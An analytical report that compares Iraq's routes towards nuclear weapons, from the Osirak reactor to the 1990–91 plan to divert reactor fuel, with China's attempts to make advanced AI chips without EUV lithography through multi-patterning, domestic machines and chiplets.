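In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. France instead sold it a research reactor for testing materials, which the French called Osirak and the Iraqis Tammuz-1. Its fuel was 93% U-235, with hardly any U-238 to turn into plutonium. The core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which absorbs many of the spare neutrons. To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in or around the core and remove it later.

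Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made differ widely. According to Albright, Iraqi scientists calculated in late 1979 that it could make at most 2 kg a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice that and Israeli ones about four times, while the CIA's was 1 kg. Making one significant quantity would thus have taken between one and eight years. The CIA thought that a uranium blanket around the core could raise output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq could hardly build one without the French or the IAEA noticing.

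The political scientist Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that even a slower effort would have been almost impossible to hide. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool, with French technicians on site every day. The reactor would also have used more fuel than research could explain, and France supplied the fuel. France had been trying to replace that fuel with a type called Caramel, enriched to only 7%, which could not itself be used in a bomb. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, reports on documents describing secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting a weapon.

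Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, had less faith in inspections. Iraq could simply keep the inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed on during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. If Iraq had expelled everyone, it would have been left with the roughly 12 kg of highly enriched uranium that France had delivered by then, and no prospect of more. Reiter seems to have the better of this argument, at least for plutonium. (The 12 kg was itself bomb material, and Iraq did eventually try to use it.)

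Iraq's leaders did want a bomb. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the French deal the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and by July 1979 American diplomats were telling Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was after a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. The Osirak reactor was badly suited to making a bomb, but Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq bought it to gain the experience it would need if it later got a better reactor that nobody inspected.

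On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak before it had ever run. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

### Did the bombing push Iraq into secret enrichment?

Many scholars think the raid on Osirak pushed Iraq to seek a weapon in secret, and the people involved said much the same. Jafar was in detention at the time of the raid. Saddam brought him back to work that September and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel and would build it in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, the report of the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concludes that losing Osirak and failing to replace it "compelled" Iraq to pursue clandestine enrichment. In a July 1991 letter summarised by Britain's Iraq Inquiry,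 Iraq's foreign minister similarly said that Iraq had turned to self-reliance and secrecy because international guarantees had not protected its facilities.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The foreign minister was explaining away a programme that inspectors had just exposed, and he still called it peaceful. Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before the raid, and much of the programme's growth came years after it. The Iraq Survey Group dates the first serious steps towards a nuclear infrastructure to the late 1980s, near the end of the war with Iran. That war must also have been a reason for wanting a bomb.

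Others think the raid delayed Iraq's programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) is otherwise critical of such strikes but accepts that this one set the programme back. Jeremy Tamsett makes the fullest case for a delay, arguing that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumed Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. He also thinks Iraq would not have had a working bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because it had not solved the problems of weapon design.

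Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, accepts part of each case. She finds that the attack set off a new covert weapons programme but left Iraq with a slower and harder technical route. This seems about right, though "set off" may be a little strong given what Saddam had been saying since 1975. Even with Osirak intact, Iraq would probably have looked for a secret route eventually, because inspectors would have hindered weapons work there. The raid made Iraq do so sooner and with more money, and removed the one large project that foreigners could watch.

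### The plans Iraq dropped

Iraq kept pursuing plutonium at first. It tried to replace Osirak, but nobody would sell it another reactor. It then asked companies in five countries about building one underground. The Russians forecast huge costs, and another foreign firm warned that intelligence agencies would probably detect it anyway.

The most serious plan was Project 182, a 40-megawatt reactor modelled on a Canadian one called NRX, which would have made 8–10 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. It was to run on natural uranium, which Iraq had, and reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the ruins of its Osirak reactor. But it also needed 30–40 tonnes of heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. Iraq had no plant to make heavy water, and its research had not got beyond reading and preliminary laboratory measurements. Iraq stopped the project at the design stage in 1988. It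 cited the lack of heavy water and competition for workshops and skilled people from its enrichment programmes, which included the calutrons it had adopted after losing Osirak.

Only laboratory work remained. Iraq had a small Soviet-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha, the IRT-5000, and a radiochemistry laboratory that an Italian company had equipped. In 1988 scientists there extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium from a used fuel element exempt from inspection. They later extracted another 2.7 grams from uranium fuel they had made themselves and irradiated in secret, in breach of Iraq's agreement with the IAEA. According to the Wisconsin Project, they took this fuel out of the reactor at times so that visiting inspectors would not find it. The total of about 5 grams is 0.06% of a significant quantity. The work was valuable to Iraq as practice in the chemistry, which proved useful in 1990.

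### India and North Korea

India got the kind of reactor that Iraq wanted. Canada supplied CIRUS, a 40-megawatt reactor based on the same NRX design, which began running in 1960, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. India built its own reprocessing plant in the 1960s, and in May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS, which it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test led suppliers to tighten their controls, which Albright gives as one reason Iraq failed to buy a natural-uranium reactor from Canada or France.

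North Korea built its own reactor at Yongbyon, which started up in 1986. It uses natural uranium and graphite, both of which the country could produce, and resembles a 1950s design that Britain had described openly. It produces about 25 megawatts of heat and can make around 6 kg of plutonium a year. North Korea shut it down under a 1994 agreement with the United States, restarted it after the agreement collapsed, and tested its first bomb in 2006. The reactor was an alternative route around controls on enrichment, but it got around controls on reactors by replication. An old, well-documented design made that feasible, much as the published Oak Ridge reports had helped Iraq with calutrons.

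Both programmes were slow. India took 14 years from starting its reactor to its first test. North Korea took 20, although the agreement accounts for about eight of those years and politics for part of the rest. Iraq never had a suitable reactor to start from.

### What suppliers can control and outsiders can see

A chain reaction in natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, which leaves heavy water or very pure graphite. A state with enriched fuel can use ordinary water, but then it depends on an enrichment plant. Few plants make heavy water in quantity, so it has long been a chokepoint. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs attacked the Vemork plant to keep its heavy water from Germany. Graphite is harder to control because other industries use it, though reactors need an unusually pure grade.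 Suppliers can also restrict whole reactors, fuel, and reprocessing equipment.

A running reactor is difficult to hide because its heat has to go into a river, a lake or the air. Heat alone may not reveal a site, since outsiders misread Tarmiya even though it had transformers for about three times as much power as Project 182 would have given off. But a reactor also needs a cooling system and somewhere to keep used fuel, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap and can be detected downwind.

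A reactor is easier to miss before it starts up. According to American officials, Syria put walls and a roof around one at Al-Kibar so that it looked like an ordinary building from above. They became sure of what it was only in 2007, with the help of photographs from inside, and Israel bombed it that September. Detecting a reactor doesn't stop it, either. The United States watched Yongbyon by satellite from the early 1980s, but North Korea still built a bomb.

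### The crash programme of 1990–91

The crash programme needed neither a large enrichment plant nor a plutonium reactor, since Iraq meant to divert HEU fuel that it already had. Diversion is neither an alternative route nor replication, because the supplier has already handed over the controlled item and is relying on a promise about its use. (India did the same with CIRUS.)

Iraq had 175 HEU fuel elements. By Albright's figures, they contained 39.5 kg of uranium when new, averaging 84% U-235. That is about 33 kg of U-235, more than one significant quantity, although the reactors had since used up some of it. Hussein Kamel wanted a bomb within six months, by the end of February 1991.

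Technicians planned to dissolve one fuel element a day, beginning with the fresh and lightly used fuel, which was easier to handle. At that pace the work would have taken almost six months, though an IAEA inspector thought they could have gone faster. The staff had learned the chemistry in the plutonium laboratory. A second group would turn the uranium into metal buttons of about 250 grams each. Such small batches reduced the risk of an accidental chain reaction but wasted material, and that loss alone might have kept Iraq from making a second bomb.

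The Soviet fuel was below weapon grade, so Iraq also wanted to enrich it further in about 50 centrifuges. Only about 20 of the 50 rotors in stock were good enough, and the embargo stopped a machine for making more in Jordan, on its way to Iraq. As of December, the centrifuges were due to receive uranium in July 1991 and finish three to six months later. Iraqi scientists therefore calculated whether a bomb could work without further enrichment of the uranium.

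By mid-January Iraq had tested the chemical plant without radioactive material and cut the ends off one fresh fuel element. Then the bombing started, and Iraq never extracted any HEU. Several inspectors later estimated that it could have finished a crude device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved its remaining design problems. Even the end of 1991 is well before Tarmiya could have produced enough uranium for a first bomb. But Iraq could hardly have diverted fuel twice, because the stock was fixed, no supplier would have replaced it, and at its next visit the IAEA would have found the fuel missing or been refused entry.

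At the height of the bombing, Iraqi crews moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. Thorne recalls with some surprise that they readily showed the pits to the first inspectors. According to a UN inspection report, the fresh Soviet fuel left by air in November 1991. The last of the irradiated fuel followed in February 1994.

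## Printing advanced chips with older lithography

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 on immersion DUV machines, and commercial production with EUV began only in 2019 (Low, Turner and Dean, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study for the AI Futures Project). A chipmaker that cannot buy EUV machines can therefore start by repeating what TSMC has already done, much as Iraq started from Oak Ridge's published work. The task gets harder at about the 5 nm node, which TSMC reached in 2020 using EUV.

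### How fine a pattern each machine can print

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on three numbers:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch of a row of lines is the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. Half the pitch is the width of one line when the lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and a wider cone carries finer detail. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine raises it to 1.35. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the angle of the lighting and the design of the mask (the plate that carries the pattern). It cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure, and 0.28 is close to the best that factories manage.

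With k₁ at 0.28, the two kinds of machine compare as follows:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- Standard EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 11.5 nm

ASML's figure of 13 nm for its standard EUV machines corresponds to a k₁ of about 0.32. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than DUV light, but the pattern is only 3.5 times finer because the mirrors in an EUV machine take in a much narrower cone of light than the lenses in a DUV machine.

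The finest lines in a 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of roughly 15 to 20 nm, despite the name. EUV can print them in one exposure, but the smallest half-pitch an immersion machine can print in one exposure is at least twice as large.

### Double and quadruple patterning

In an ordinary lithography step, the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and the lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. A chemical bath washes away part of the film, and an etching machine cuts into the areas the film no longer covers.

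The simplest form of double patterning divides the lines between two masks. Suppose a design calls for lines with a half-pitch of 20 nm. Each mask carries every other line, so its half-pitch is 40 nm, which an immersion machine can just print. The factory prints the odd-numbered lines and etches them into a hard film on the wafer. Then it coats the wafer again, prints the even-numbered lines in the gaps and etches them into the same film. A final etch copies the combined pattern into the material below.

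The even lines have to land exactly halfway between the odd ones. If the intended gap is 20 nm and the even lines land 3 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm, and some wires may touch or behave differently from their neighbours. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives the alignment accuracy of ASML's best immersion machine as 2.5 nm, which is an eighth of the intended gap.

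Self-aligned double patterning avoids the need to fit one set of lines between another. It needs only one exposure for the lines themselves:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines with a pitch of 80 nm, and an etching step trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition machine covers the lines and the gaps with an even film, 20 nm thick.
3. An etching machine removes the film from all the flat surfaces. What remains is a thin wall on each side of every temporary line.
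4. Another etch dissolves the temporary lines and leaves the walls standing. There are now two walls for each original line, with a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The walls act as a stencil for etching the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls as the new temporary lines. Each original line then yields four, with a pitch of 20 nm and a half-pitch of 10 nm. In principle, that is finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure.

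But this method can produce only parallel lines, joined in loops at their ends. A working circuit needs breaks in particular places, so the factory has to cut the lines with further exposures. These must again be aligned precisely, so that each cut hits one line without damaging those beside it. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, notes that quadruple patterning is prone to alignment errors, which raise the defect rate. It also mentions a late-2023 patent from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, that uses the method to reach 5 nm-class performance without EUV.

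### Why each extra step is expensive

A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, and about a dozen of its most critical layers need two to four exposures each on immersion machines. That adds 12 to 36 exposures, or 15–45%. Demand for immersion machines rises by a larger percentage, presumably because many of the easier layers are printed on cheaper equipment. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as TSMC, which also uses EUV. Each added exposure also requires its own mask, coating, etching, cleaning and measurement.

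The effect on yield can be larger, because losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each added exposure, with the steps around it, spoils 1% of the dies. After 36 exposures, only 70% of the dies are good. If each spoils 0.1%, 96% survive. Such differences are why the same machines can make money in one factory and lose money in another, and why experienced engineers matter so much. Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of China's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), came from TSMC and Samsung. He raised the yield of SMIC's 14 nm process from 3% to 95% in less than a year, according to the AI Futures Project study.

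### SMIC from 7 nm to N+3

SMIC had no EUV machines but was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, four years after TSMC. Its most advanced process in mass production is now N+3, which Huawei uses for the Kirin 9030 phone processor and the Ascend 950, its main AI processor of 2026.

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia has chosen for its Rubin processors. SMIC therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors. Its next process, N+4, should reach 137 million, about 20% more, and will probably first appear in a Huawei AI processor in late 2028. TSMC will also have moved to a denser process by then, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's until at least 2030.

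The gap with foreign chips includes efficiency as well as density. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of the phone processor that found progress in density but significantly lower efficiency than foreign rivals. A less efficient chip needs more electricity for the same work, and better patterning alone won't necessarily fix that.

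Whether N+3 deserves to count as 7 nm or 5 nm is partly a matter of labels. Lee puts it in the 7 nm class, and Epoch AI places both N+3 and N+4 somewhere between 5 and 7 nm. DUV could in theory go further, at the price of even more exposures, but Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. (Huawei hopes to get around the limit by stacking layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding.)

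### What a 5 nm chip costs without EUV

Two published estimates of SMIC's 5 nm costs look fairly similar. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. TrendForce reports a cost per wafer up to 50% higher than TSMC's and yields as low as 33%.

These figures are weak evidence. TrendForce took its numbers from the technology site Wccftech, which cited data from institutional investors, and nothing suggests that SMIC confirmed them. The two estimates are similar, but that adds little support because they may come from the same source. The figures also seem to describe a process still in development. According to the AI Futures Project study, SMIC had apparently not reached a workable yield at 5 nm by June 2026.

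It is also unclear whether the 50% higher cost already includes the cost of failed dies. If it does, SMIC's cost per working die is only 1.5 times TSMC's. If the 50% applies to whole wafers, and 80% of TSMC's dies work, SMIC's cost per working die would be 3.6 times TSMC's at a yield of 33%, and 6 times at 20%. TrendForce's wording refers to wafers, which favours the higher range.

A yield figure also means little without the size of the die. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per unit area and A is the die's area. A yield of 20% on a phone processor of 100 mm² would imply a yield of 0.16% on an AI die of 400 mm², which would make the process useless for AI. If the 20% refers instead to a large AI die of 665 mm², the 400 mm² die would have a yield of 38%, which a customer with state backing could accept. Designers can also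 save some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts. Huawei's decision to use N+3 for its main AI processor suggests that SMIC's yields on that process, at least, are closer to the tolerable level.

So a 5 nm-class die probably costs between 1.5 and 6 times as much to make with older lithography. This range is hard to narrow without data from SMIC.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

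Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025. Its best model that year, the 910C, is much weaker evidence than some people think that China can make competitive AI chips without EUV. A teardown described by Epoch AI found that it contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Fedasiuk and Torres think most of Huawei's 2025 shipments used wafers that TSMC made before American sanctions cut off the supply.

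SMIC made some of the dies, so the 910C is not evidence that the DUV route failed. But most of that year's production seems to have depended on the front company and the stockpile, which would make it mainly a measure of Huawei's success in obtaining the controlled item. An analyst who credited SMIC with all 800,000 processors would have overestimated the alternative route, as did the inspectors who mistook the Iraqi calutrons' "availability" for their output.

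The Ascend 950 is a better test, because Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for it. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm², or 40% less silicon in total. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to get more working ones from a less mature process. The strongest version of the 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100.

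Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would need more than 2 million working dies from SMIC. If Huawei delivers that many, that will show that multi-patterning can supply AI processors in volume, though not that those processors can match Nvidia's.

### What SMIC still needs from abroad

SMIC makes its advanced chips with Dutch machines. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of the immersion lithography market at 98.7%, and Japan's Nikon has the rest. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share at 90%.

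China has bought many of these machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion systems worldwide in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that about 90 of them went to China, for $5–7 billion. They applied China's 70% share of all DUV sales to the immersion machines, so the true number could be somewhat different. Low and colleagues write that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That figure must cover only some types of DUV machine, because 70% of ASML's 374 DUV shipments in 2024 alone would be about 260. Either way, China has well over a hundred machines that could do this work, and it can still import one capable model, the NXT:1980Di, which ASML introduced in 2015.

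That appears to be more than enough for AI processors. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 20%, 28 of them work, so the 2 million or so dies for the Ascend 950 would require around 76,000 wafers. At 116 exposures per wafer (80 plus the largest addition above), they would need about 9 million exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical limit for one machine at 2.4 million wafer passes a year, so four machines running nonstop would be enough, or about fifteen at a quarter of their rated speed. Low and colleagues argue that China cannot expand 7 nm production without more machines, imported or domestic. That is surely right over time, since phone chips and many other products compete for the same equipment. But the machines already in China have plenty of spare capacity for AI processors alone, whose production is currently limited more by memory.

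A ban on new sales would therefore take years to have its full effect, but a ban on servicing could work sooner. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. Fedasiuk and Torres propose stopping this servicing. That would make it harder to keep the machines accurate to a few nanometres, and multi-patterning tolerates very little error, so they overstate the case when they write that a 5 nm process would give Huawei a "sanction-proof pathway" to advanced processors. A bill before Congress would cut off servicing, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories are already preparing by using independent engineers and grey-market parts. It is uncertain how long that could keep the machines running well enough for 7 nm.

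China also depends, less visibly, on imported photoresist. Chinese suppliers have under 1% of the market for the type that immersion machines use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and Japan is a main source. A factory uses resist for every exposure, so multi-patterning increases the amount it has to import.

The route moves some of the work to equipment that China can make. Self-aligned patterning can replace a second exposure with several rounds of deposition and etching. According to Tom's Hardware, domestic suppliers provided more than 40% of the deposition and etching equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, compared with 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. The most advanced deposition and etching machines are still mostly foreign, and export controls cover many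 of them, but Chinese makers have a better chance of replacing these than of replacing ASML's lithography machines.

### China's own immersion machines

China is also trying to replicate foreign lithography machines, starting with immersion DUV. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun producing immersion DUV machines. According to the report, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, the machines need further testing and are far from matching ASML's. Aishengna took in teams from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a younger firm with links to Huawei.

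Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 immersion systems a year. The first Chinese machines were due to go to SMIC and two other chipmakers for trials, not for volume production. They reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. But Aishengna has published neither their speed nor their alignment accuracy, the two figures that matter most for multi-patterning, and a machine that aligns well enough for one exposure may not be accurate enough for four.

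Many of the critical parts come from Japan, so even this attempt at replication depends on imports that governments could restrict. Late deliveries by Chinese suppliers have held production to about five machines. SMEE, by contrast, said in November 2026 that more than 90% of the key components in its own front-end machines (those that pattern the chips themselves) were domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The claim is hard to interpret without knowing which parts are still imported or how well the machines work. SMEE also has a poor record, having announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023 that no factory has put to use. Its most advanced product on sale is a 90 nm machine without immersion.

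Low and colleagues try to forecast when China will have domestic machines that produce 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale. They use ASML's history in two ways:

- The industry needed 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine, in 1988, to 7 nm production in 2018. Adding that to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. A similar count from ASML's and SMEE's first DUV products gives 2038.
- Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's machines from about 2007. ASML took another eight years to produce a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took eleven to start making 7 nm chips. That gives 2033 to 2036.

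They settle on the mid-2030s. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China and expects fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

The forecast is useful because it doesn't rely on announcements, but it is based on only one company's history. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which designs worked, can take apart the ASML machines it owns, and can hire former ASML employees. AI may also speed up the engineering considerably, as the study acknowledges, and ASML's history doesn't account for that. But ASML had world-class suppliers, and its customers wanted its machines, whereas Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines to domestic ones whenever they could get them.

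The timing also depends on the standard. Low and colleagues require commercial-scale production, but a government might run slow, wasteful machines that no commercial factory would choose, as Iraq did with its calutrons. By that lower standard, the early 2030s seem more likely than the middle of the decade, if the trials at SMIC go reasonably well.

### The EUV prototype

Chinese EUV lithography is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project involving Huawei had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to TrendForce's summary of the report, *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), the machine contains parts from older ASML systems, and the government wants working chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Tom's Hardware reports that more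 than 3,000 researchers are working on the programme. The prototype had produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer.

Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, pointed out that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried, and that Reuters gave no details of the optics, the masks or the stages that move the wafer. This is a fair objection to calling the machine a "prototype". But a working light source is a necessary step, and the project has people who know the remaining steps. Reuters's sources said the machine would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML employees, much as Iraq's centrifuges depended on a few Germans.

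The light source is a serious obstacle. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirror absorbs around 30% of the light that hits it, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. The resist needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source requires a longer exposure.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, showed an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts and said about 90% of its components were domestic. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) compares this with ASML's 250-watt source, which supported 125 wafers an hour in 2018, and its 1,000-watt demonstration in 2025. If speed were proportional to power, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. This estimate is rough because Langdao does not specify where in the system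 it measured the output, and no Chinese company has a complete machine to put the source in.

Staff at the exhibition said that mass production of the source was three to five years away. Other Chinese groups may have more powerful sources. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's current production machines. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. They suggest that publicity about prototypes helps attract funding and persuade foreign governments that controls are pointless.

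Low and colleagues reach a similar date using the same methods they used for DUV. The industry took 23 years to get from its first organised EUV effort, in 1997, to 5 nm production. Adding 23 years to the start of China's programme, in 2015 or 2021, gives 2038 or 2044. Comparing the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's early demonstration machines gives 2037 to 2039. Patel expects China to have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The two views are closer than they look, since ASML had such machines for 13 years before anyone used EUV commercially.

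### Lithography without DUV or EUV

Some methods use neither EUV nor DUV light. China's Xizhi machine draws circuits directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons and needs no mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the machine has to cover the wafer point by point, so it is far too slow for volume production, though it is useful for research and for making masks. Nanoimprint machines press the pattern into the resist with a stamp, but there is no good evidence that anyone uses them to make advanced AI processors. For now, a chipmaker without EUV has to use immersion DUV to produce AI processors in quantity.

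## Chiplets, stacked dies and memory supply

Multi-patterning adds defects, which hurt AI processors more than phone chips because AI processors need far more silicon. Designers can recover much of the loss by making several small dies and joining them.

### Why small dies suit a weak process

Under the e^(−DA) rule for random defects, a known yield for one die size gives the yield for every other size. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with a die of 137 mm², and assumes that 70% of the dies work. Since e^(−137D) = 0.70, the defect density D is about 0.0026 per mm², or one fatal defect for every 384 mm². The same density gives these yields for larger dies:

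| Die area | Average number of fatal defects | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 0.36 | 70% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 1.04 | 35% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 1.73 | 18% |
| 800 mm² | 2.08 | 12% |

The 70% is an assumption, not a figure from SMIC. Real defects tend to cluster, so large dies usually have slightly better yields than this.

Replacing an 800 mm² die with two 400 mm² chiplets nearly triples the number of working processors per wafer, because the factory can test the small dies and discard the bad ones before joining them. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², of which 49 would work, enough for 24 two-die processors. The same wafer would hold about 70 dies of 800 mm², of which only 9 would work. If the factory joined the small dies without testing them first, there would be no gain, since both dies in a pair would work only 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of the time,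 the same as for a single 800 mm² die.

Splitting a die helps less when the manufacturing process produces fewer defects. With one fatal defect per 1,000 mm², the yield is 67% for the smaller dies and 45% for the full-size die, so splitting produces only one and a half times as many processors. Yield matters less as a reason for the two-die design of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, since each die is already close to the maximum size.

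Other Chinese designers are doing the same as Huawei. Cambricon, its main domestic rival, puts two dies in its new 690 processor, according to a brokerage note cited in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a report from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

### What joining the dies costs

A signal between neighbouring circuits on one die travels a tiny distance. A signal to another die has to leave through a contact, cross the interposer and enter through a second contact, which takes more energy and time. The circuits that drive these signals also take up silicon that could have been used for arithmetic.

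Space for the contacts is limited too. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's chip business, explains why in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). In a conventional package, data and power enter a die across its edges. Doubling the length of each edge quadruples the die's area and computing power, but only doubles the space for these connections. Larger dies are therefore harder to keep supplied with data, and the problem remains when designers place more dies side by side.

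Each extra part is also another chance for the packaging to fail. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. If each of these ten parts had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, 82% of the packages would work. Epoch AI assumes 80% in its estimates for the 910C, so Huawei needs 25% more of every part than ends up in working processors. Huawei could tolerate losing logic dies at that rate, but a failed package can also destroy good memory, which is much harder for it to replace.

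Chiplets reduce the yield penalty of older lithography but not its higher electricity use, because joining dies does not make the transistors more efficient. Each transistor uses as much energy to switch as it did before, so a processor with twice as many draws about twice the power, plus whatever the link between the dies needs.

### CoWoS and its Chinese substitutes

TSMC's CoWoS method provides dense wiring between the logic and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and it also allows very large packages. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 850 mm². TSMC plans to go from 5.5 reticles (about 4,700 mm²) in 2026 to 9.5 in 2027 and 14 (about 12,000 mm²) in 2028. Nvidia can fill the extra space with more logic and memory.

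Older lithography is much less of an obstacle for interposers than for logic dies. An interposer usually contains only wiring, and the wires are far wider than those in an advanced logic die, so old machines can print them. It is harder to place many dies accurately and to keep a large package from warping as it heats and cools.

The Chinese companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for customers around the world for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis study, puts 2025 production of Huawei's 910C processor at 653,000. Chinese firms presumably did most of the packaging, since Huawei could not openly use TSMC. Patel and colleagues assume that these firms have lower packaging yields than TSMC and the leading foreign assembly companies, but the output is still substantial.

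It is harder to judge whether the same firms can make much larger packages, because there is little public data on their yields or capacity. Some have announced more ambitious designs. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes plans by the Chinese firm DFSX to combine chiplets with stacked memory, but these plans are far from evidence of volume production.

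Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging. It intends to double the performance of its AI processors in each of the next two generations, so that the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be four times as fast as the 950. If SMIC's N+4 process provided its 20% gain in density and the rest of the speedup came from extra silicon, the 970 would need roughly 2,700 mm² of logic, or nearly seven dies of the size Huawei uses now. Faster clocks and better circuit designs could provide some of the improvement, but most of it will probably have to come from larger dies, more dies, or both.

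### The Ascend 950 against the H100 and B300

Companies state the arithmetic speed of AI processors in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of operations a second. The Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia's H100 reaches about 2. With 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, the 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS. Nvidia's recent B300, from the Blackwell generation, reaches 13.5, or 6.75 times as much.

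The H100 has a single die of 814 mm², about the same area as the 950's two dies together. Huawei has therefore used chiplets to match the H100's silicon area, but the 950 does half as much arithmetic. Some of that shortfall may be deliberate, since Huawei gave up part of the die area to make the 950 easier to program. The B300 has about twice as much logic silicon as the 950, and the rest of its lead, a factor of more than three, comes from denser transistors, higher power and better design.

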